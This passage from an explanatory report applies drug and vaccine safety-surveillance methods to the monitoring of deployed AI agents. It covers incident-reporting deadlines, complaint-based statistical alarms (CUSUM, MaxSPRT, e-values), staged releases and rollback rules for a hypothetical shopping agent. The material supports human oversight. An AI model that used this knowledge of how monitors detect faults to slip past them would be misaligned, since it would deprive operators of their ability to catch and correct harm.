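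Drug regulators can also estimate exposure from sales or doses, as they did when they judged the clotting cases after the Janssen vaccine. AI companies know how often people use their systems but do not have to publish the figures, so Mengesha and colleagues had to work from web traffic. An outside body that collects reports about an AI system often has no denominator.

The operator, however, has detailed logs, which no drug maker has. Merck could not look up which rofecoxib users had suffered heart attacks. A shopping agent's operator can take a single complaint about an overpriced shirt and check every recent purchase for the same mistake, including those no shopper reported. One report can therefore be enough to start a search, long before there are enough reports to trigger a statistical alarm. The operator can also run old requests through a new version to see whether the fault remains,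 a test that drug makers cannot run on past patients.

Logs often don't record what happened after a system acted. A transcript can show that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer, but not whether the user acted on it. Many operators are also poorly prepared to use their logs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compiles the obstacles from 87 papers and three workshops. Complex systems often scatter their logs across many computers. Privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing logs, and a company that builds on another firm's model may see only part of what happened.

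Confirmed outcomes can be late, expensive or unavailable, as with card fraud. Workshop participants also wanted thresholds for triggering a review or correction, and said it was often unclear what to do after a monitor detects something unusual. Some did not know where to report bad model behaviour that was not a security flaw. Others noted that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that existing monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Rao and colleagues document these complaints but do not measure how common each problem is or set a standard for solving them.

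The medical comparison therefore fits outsiders better than operators. A regulator or researcher without access to logs faces the same underreporting and publicity effects as VAERS, with less information about exposure. An operator with good logs can investigate much faster than a drug maker if it checks them.

### Whether reports arrive in time for a pull-back

Mandatory reports are too slow to be an operator's main trigger. Under Article 73, a provider may take up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, and the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Suppose this rule applied to the shopping agent and its operator noticed the doubled error rate on day 28. If the provider and the authority used all the time allowed and the operator did nothing in the meantime, the agent would have made 1,000 extra bad purchases by day 50, up from 560 on day 28.

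Shorter deadlines would help only a little, because a company has to discover an incident before it can report it, and by then it can already pause the system. A report is more useful when the company refuses to pause it and a regulator has the power to intervene. The 24-hour rule in SB 53 could serve this purpose in an emergency, but it will rarely apply because the law's definitions are narrow.

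Prompt reports could also warn other companies that use the same model, but California's annual summaries will be too late and too vague for that. The EU's national authorities must immediately notify the European Commission of serious incidents, but Article 73 does not require anyone to warn other companies. The Commission has published a draft reporting template and wants its approach to align with the OECD's. A common format would make incidents easier to compare later, even if it did not speed up the first response.

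The news databases are likewise mainly useful for learning from past failures. Before launching an agent, an operator can search them for incidents involving similar systems and test its own agent for the same faults. User reports are the most promising source of a timely trigger, because they can contain information the operator does not already have. They would work best if the app automatically attached the agent's version and the relevant log to each report, so that staff could start searching for similar cases the same day.

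## Setting a rule for pulling an agent back

Staff can use the agent's version and log attached to a complaint to work out where to look, but they also need a rule for how many such complaints justify a pull-back. An operator should set that number before it releases an update, because afterwards the people who built the update may keep asking to wait for more data. The shopping agent from the opening calculations, which makes 10,000 purchases a day, can serve as an example.

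### The harm, the baseline and the tolerable loss

The operator first chooses which harm to count, and counts each type of mistake separately. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent's only mistake is ordering the wrong item, which it does in 0.2% of purchases.

The operator next needs a baseline and estimates of the reporting delay and reporting rate. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data as a baseline. That may be enough for measures available immediately, such as how often an agent hands a task to a person, but it is too short for complaints with a median delay of 30 days. By the end of a new agent's fourth week, shoppers have sent only about a quarter of the complaints they will eventually make about purchases from those weeks. An operator that used this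 period as its baseline would later see daily complaints almost quadruple even if the agent had not changed.

Baselines can also drift. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of US vaccine monitoring on old data. An older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what researchers expected from earlier studies. The rate of recorded seizures had been changing over the years, probably because data collection had improved.

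To estimate the reporting rate, the operator can contact a random sample of buyers and check what share of those who received a wrong item had already complained. The sample has to be large, because finding 100 wrong items requires following up about 50,000 purchases. Even then, if 25 of those 100 buyers had complained, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. An alarm that compares complaints before and after an update can work without the reporting rate, but the operator needs it to estimate from complaints how much harm occurred.

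The operator then sets a tolerable loss, say 100 extra bad purchases per update. A doubled error rate causes 20 extra bad purchases a day, so an update released to everyone would exceed the limit after five days. The operator can detect the doubling from complaints only after 28 days, or 14 if it sorts them by purchase date, so no complaint threshold can keep the loss within the limit at full release.

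### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

The alarms so far have used a threshold of three standard deviations above the baseline. A large count exceeds that threshold by chance in about 1 in 740 checks, but an operator checks every day. With a baseline of five complaints a day, the threshold is 12 complaints in a day, and a harmless agent reaches it about once every 180 days. That makes two false alarms a year on average, and an 86% chance of at least one.

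Repeatedly testing a growing total causes the same problem. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, considered trials of two equally good treatments in which researchers test for a difference at the 5% level. One test gives them a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist. The chance rises to 14% with five tests, 19% with ten and 37% with 100. If they never stop testing, they are certain to find one eventually. Pocock's remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and use a stricter level for each, about 1% if there will be ten.

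### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, allows the operator to look every day for as long as the agent runs. Each day the operator adds the evidence for a fault to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. A long good spell therefore cannot offset a new fault. If $x_t$ is the number of complaints on day $t$, the chart for a rise from five complaints a day to ten is

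$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t \ln 2 - 5).$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ gives a simpler version, in which the operator adds each day's complaints and subtracts 7.2.

A chart's performance is measured by the average time until a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) credits the statistician Gary Lorden with the first theory, in 1971, of how to limit the worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) sets the threshold at the logarithm of the desired time between false alarms. For an average of at least 365 days, the threshold is 5.9, or 8.5 in the simpler version. Suppose shoppers send 9, 6, 12 and 11 complaints on four successive days. In the simpler version, the total goes from 1.8 to 0.6, 5.4 and 9.2, so it passes 8.5 and sets off the alarm on the fourth day.

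If complaints arrived immediately, this chart would detect the doubled error rate in about three days. With the 30-day median delay, the expected number of complaints does not exceed 7.2 a day until day 26. If complaints exactly matched their expected numbers, the alarm would come around day 43, though random variation will often trigger it sooner.

The operator can fix the chart by counting only complaints about purchases made since the update. Each day, it then subtracts the number of these complaints that the old error rate and usual delay would have produced, rather than the full baseline. The expected total then reaches the threshold around day 18, after 360 extra bad purchases. The earlier figure of 14 days did not account for checking the chart every day.

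### The maximized sequential probability ratio test

The operator has to choose the size of the increase before it can set up this CUSUM. The maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published in 2011, uses whichever increase fits the data best. If $c$ reports have arrived and the old error rate would have produced $\mu$ by now, the evidence for an increase is

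$$\text{LLR} = \mu - c + c \ln(c/\mu)$$

when $c$ is greater than $\mu$, and zero otherwise. The test signals when this figure reaches a critical value, which already allows for continuous looking.

*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) tabulates these critical values. If the operator tests an update until 50 complaints would be expected at the old rate, around day 34, and requires at least six complaints for a signal, the critical value is 3.32. At the point where eight complaints would be expected, 16 complaints give a score of 3.1 and 17 give 3.8, so the seventeenth triggers the alarm. The test is almost certain to detect a doubled rate, and on average does so when 8.2 complaints would have been expected at the old rate, around day 13. A harmless update has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm at some point during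 the test.

These thresholds are almost the same as a line set three standard deviations above the expected count. Either rule requires 17 complaints when the operator expects eight, and 27 when it expects 15. An operator that checks the three-standard-deviation line daily for a month therefore has about a 5% risk of a false alarm, far above the risk from a single check.

Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring a minimum of three to six reports before an alarm usually speeds up the test, because ruling out alarms based on one or two early reports allows a lower critical value later. Such a minimum suits ordinary mistakes, but not a single catastrophic one.

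*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied the MaxSPRT retrospectively to insurance claims for more than 43 million vaccinated people, testing the data as they would have stood at the end of each month. In the data to 30 September 2021, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after a first dose of an mRNA vaccine crossed the threshold among people aged 18 to 39, with 11 cases, about seven times the expected number. The Korean authorities announced a causal link five and a half months later, on 14 March 2022. The test gave no signal for heart attacks, or for a bowel condition that the researchers had included because vaccines were not thought to cause it.

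The authorities might not have gained the full five and a half months. Claims can take three months or more to become available, and doctors in Korea already knew of myocarditis cases abroad, which may have made them quicker to diagnose it. Jeong and colleagues also tested many combinations of age, vaccine and dose without correcting for the number of tests.

### Late, missing and withdrawn reports

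Jeong and colleagues multiplied the expected number of cases by the share of claims that usually arrives by each date. The shopping agent's operator has to adjust its expected number of complaints in the same way. If it instead compared the complaints received so far with the eventual total expected at the old error rate, a doubled error rate would look better than normal until day 69.

Some reports are wrong and are later removed from the count, as when a shopper disputes a charge and then remembers approving it. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, found that counting such reports causes more false alarms in this type of test, while adding late reports to the next test does not. In their simulations, one false report raised the risk of a false alarm from 4.8% to 8.5%, and three raised it to 17%. They propose setting the threshold high enough to allow for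 an expected number of false reports. Allowing for each additional false report delayed the signal by roughly two to three events.

A newer family of tests has no fixed end date. They use e-values, which *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) defines as nonnegative measures of evidence that average at most one if nothing is wrong. Such a measure has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 by luck. For a doubled complaint rate, one e-value is

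$$E = 2^{c} e^{-\mu}.$$

With eight complaints expected and 16 received, the measure is about 22, enough for an alarm. With 15 received, it is only 11. If the operator updates the measure as complaints arrive, the 5% limit covers all the checks combined. *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values* (2025) emphasizes that this guarantee holds whenever and for whatever reason monitoring stops. The operator could therefore extend a test because the evidence is unclear, which would invalidate Pocock's method. Like the other tests, this one still needs the right expected count, so none of them can correct for a news story that makes shoppers more likely to complain.

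### Ways to shorten the wait

A better test saves days, but the operator can save more time by getting better data or releasing the update to fewer people. The table uses the original rule of three standard deviations, so its figures are comparable with the earlier ones.

| Method | Days until the alarm | Extra bad purchases by then |
|---|---|---|
| Full release, complaints by arrival date | 28 | 560 |
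| Full release, complaints by purchase date | 14 | 280 |
| Full release, follow-up of 200 random purchases a day | 25 | 500 |
| Full release, follow-up of 2,000 a day | 5 | 100 |
| Release to a tenth, complaints by arrival date | 71 | 142 |
| Release to a tenth, complaints by purchase date | 47 | 94 |
| Release to a tenth, follow-up of 200 a day | 25 | 50 |
| Release to a tenth, follow-up of all 1,000 a day | 7 | 14 |

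In a follow-up, the operator asks the shopper whether the purchase was right and gets the answer within two days. Among 200 purchases followed up each day, the operator expects 0.4 bad ones at the old rate and 0.8 at the new one. Over 22.5 days, those add up to nine and 18, a difference of three standard deviations. The answers take two more days, for a total of 24.5. At full release, this is slower than sorting complaints by purchase date. When only a tenth of traffic gets the update, the same follow-up is faster because complaints are scarce.

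Asking people about harm can reveal far more than waiting for them to report it. *Adverse events following measles-mumps-rubella-varicella vaccine* discusses an eight-year Italian study of spontaneous reports that recorded no fever-related seizures after a combined childhood vaccine. Programmes that followed up children found 1.7 and 2.6 per 1,000. But people do not report everything even when asked. In *SMS-Based Active Surveillance of Adverse Events following Immunization in Children*, Italian parents who received text messages reported such seizures at about a third of the rate in a systematic review.

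Many people also don't answer. An Australian text-message system received answers from 71.8% of the people it contacted about flu vaccines, according to *Challenges in implementing yearly enhanced safety surveillance of influenza vaccination in Europe*. At that rate, sending 200 messages a day would reveal the doubled error rate in about 33 days instead of 25. If dissatisfied shoppers were more likely to answer, the measured error rate would also be too high, although a comparison between two versions could still be fair.

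If the operator releases the update to a tenth of traffic, a fault takes longer to show up in complaints but causes only two extra bad purchases a day. The smaller release reduces the total harm because reporting is delayed, and a full release would harm more shoppers before the first complaints arrive. If shoppers complained immediately, the operator would need about the same number of purchases to detect the fault whatever the size of the release, so a smaller release would spread the same harm over more days.

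A staged release must therefore expand no faster than evidence about harm arrives. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) notes that Apple's App Store offers developers a fixed seven-day schedule. On that schedule, the shopping agent's update would reach everyone before 85% of the complaints about its first day had arrived. *Balancing Risk and Reward* describes an alternative in which developers set a loss budget and choose the size of each stage to limit the chance of exhausting it. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) also describes expanding a release according to how much data the test needs to detect a fault.

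The last row of the table is well within the limit of 100 extra bad purchases. The operator could release the update to a tenth of traffic, follow up every purchase and apply the MaxSPRT with a limit of 20 expected bad purchases, a minimum of six and a critical value of 3.0. If everyone answers, the test takes ten days of purchases plus two days for the last answers. It has a 95% chance of detecting a doubled error rate, typically within a week. If it misses the fault, the update will have caused about 24 extra bad purchases before the operator expands the release, and the remaining allowance will last only four days at full release.

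### Limiting harm before the alarm

Delaying the final payment to the merchant can reduce the damage even if the operator does not learn of a fault any sooner, because the shopper can cancel without a refund. This helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the operator holds payments for seven days and waits for complaints, it will stop fewer than 4% of bad purchases, because only a quarter ever lead to a complaint and only 15% of those complaints come within a week. Asking the shopper to check the order during those seven days would make the delay much more useful.

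A spending cap limits losses even before anyone notices a fault. Suppose 90% of bad purchases cost the shopper $20 and 10% cost $500. The 560 extra bad purchases before the alarm on day 28 would then cost about $38,000. Requiring the shopper's approval for purchases above $100 could prevent up to $28,000 of that, while leaving most of the small mistakes as evidence of the fault.

Easy returns help shoppers who discover a mistake late. If the operator accepts returns for 60 days, three quarters of those who would eventually complain can still get their money back. The operator can also get a second source of data by asking shoppers why they are returning an item. But it should not introduce a more generous return policy in the same week as an update, since easier refunds alone could bring in more complaints.

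### Matching the response to the evidence

Statistical tests are for harms that also happen when the agent works properly. A single event can justify a pull-back if it is severe and the log shows that the agent caused it. A few events can be enough if they are otherwise very rare, as with the clots that led to the pause of the Janssen vaccine. The operator should decide in advance what to do in each case and give staff on duty the authority to act without a meeting.

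| Evidence | Example | First action | Evidence for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One severe event | The agent spends $9,000 despite a $200 limit | Stop all purchases without approval | Staff find the cause, and the repaired agent respects the limit in repeated tests |
| A cluster of rare events | Three shoppers receive a dozen identical sofas each | Return to the previous version | Staff find all similar cases in the logs, and the repaired version handles those requests correctly |
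| A rise in a common harm | Wrong items cross the test's threshold | Stop expanding the release, return most users to the previous version and investigate | Follow-up of a small release finds a normal error rate |

AWS recommends a different division, in which automated systems investigate performance problems, people review unusual behaviour, and security problems are escalated immediately. This helps alerts reach the right people, but they still need to know how strong the evidence is.

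Vaccine authorities have responded to signs of possible harm without suspending a vaccine. In January 2023, a US monitoring system detected a possible rise in strokes among older people after an updated Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine, and CDC announced an investigation. Strokes are common in that age group, so a modest excess was a reason to look further. No other safety system found the problem, and the signal faded over eight weeks, according to *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines*.

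In 2008, US advisers dropped their preference for a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine over separate injections, according to *Varicella vaccination in Europe*. *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* puts the combined vaccine's extra risk at 4.3 fever-related seizures per 10,000 doses. The advisers did not ban the vaccine. An operator can likewise make the older version of an agent the default while letting informed users choose the new one.

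### Evidence for restarting

To learn whether a repair has worked, the operator needs new purchases by the repaired version. Suppose it releases that version to a tenth of traffic and obtains the outcomes of 10,000 purchases. It expects 20 bad purchases if the repair worked and 40 if the error rate is still doubled. If it expands the release only after finding 29 or fewer bad purchases, a repaired agent will pass this test 98% of the time and an unrepaired one about 4% of the time.

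The same trial would be almost useless for detecting a fault that affects one purchase in 100,000, because an agent that still had the fault would complete 10,000 purchases without a failure 90% of the time. For rare, severe faults, the operator has to find the cause and reproduce the failure, then check that the repaired version avoids it under varied conditions. If nobody can explain the failure, a spending cap or an approval step should stay in place after the restart.

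The operator should also set a date for reviewing a pull-back. Otherwise a restriction may last for months because nobody is responsible for ending it.

### False alarms, lost benefits and hidden complaints

An operator that tests an update every two weeks, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, will pull back about 1.3 harmless updates a year. If it tests for five independent types of mistake, the number rises to about six. Lowering the risk to 1% for each type brings the number back to about 1.3, but makes each test slower.

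Limiting a release also does harm when an update is good. Suppose an update halves bad purchases from 20 a day to ten. If the operator keeps it at a tenth of traffic for 12 days, shoppers suffer 108 bad purchases that a full release would have prevented. If the update instead doubles bad purchases, and the operator follows up 1,000 purchases a day whether the release is small or full, the small release avoids 126. The two amounts are similar, so staging helps little if good and bad updates of this size are equally common. It helps much more when faults are large. With a tenfold error rate, a full release would cause 540 extra bad purchases in the three days before its first results, compared with 54 for a small release.

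Withdrawing the agent completely can do more harm than restoring an earlier version. For example, a shopper with a disability may depend on the agent to order groceries and have no easy substitute. The previous version's known error rate is then a better benchmark than zero errors.

Any rule based on complaints also gives the operator a reason to discourage them. If the operator hides the complaint button and the reporting rate falls from 25% to 12.5%, the error rate can double while complaints stay at five a day, and the rule won't be triggered. A team that isn't responsible for the agent's sales should therefore run the random follow-up and measure what share of shoppers with a bad purchase had complained. If that share falls sharply, further releases should stop until someone explains why.

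### How often companies roll agents back

The most widely quoted figure on rollbacks comes from Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure and has a commercial interest in the subject. Its May 2026 press release reported that 74% of enterprises had "rolled back or shut down" an AI customer communications agent "due to a governance failure" (Sinch, 2026). According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), the company commissioned and sponsored the survey, and an independent panel recruited the participants. They were 2,527 directors, vice presidents and top executives at organizations with at least 1,000 employees, in ten countries and six industries. The survey excluded organizations that neither used nor planned to use AI in customer communications.

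The press release applies the 74% rollback figure to enterprises in general, but a regional edition of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* applies it only to those that had deployed an agent. The second version is more plausible because only 62% of the organizations had agents in use. If it is correct, about 46% of all organizations surveyed had rolled one back. Sinch's description of its method omits the question's wording, so the figure may combine brief returns to an earlier version with permanent shutdowns. It measures the share of organizations with at least one rollback, not the share of agents that fail.

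Among organizations that described their safeguards as fully mature, 81% had rolled back an agent. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which is plausible, but these organizations may also have run more agents or used them for longer. Either way, a regulator or customer that treated every rollback as a failure would penalize operators for responding to problems they had detected themselves.

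The most common reason was exposure of customer data, which nearly a third of organizations named, according to Customer Experience Dive. Another 16% cited being unable to work out what had gone wrong. These organizations can restore an earlier version of the agent, but they cannot test whether a new version has removed the cause.
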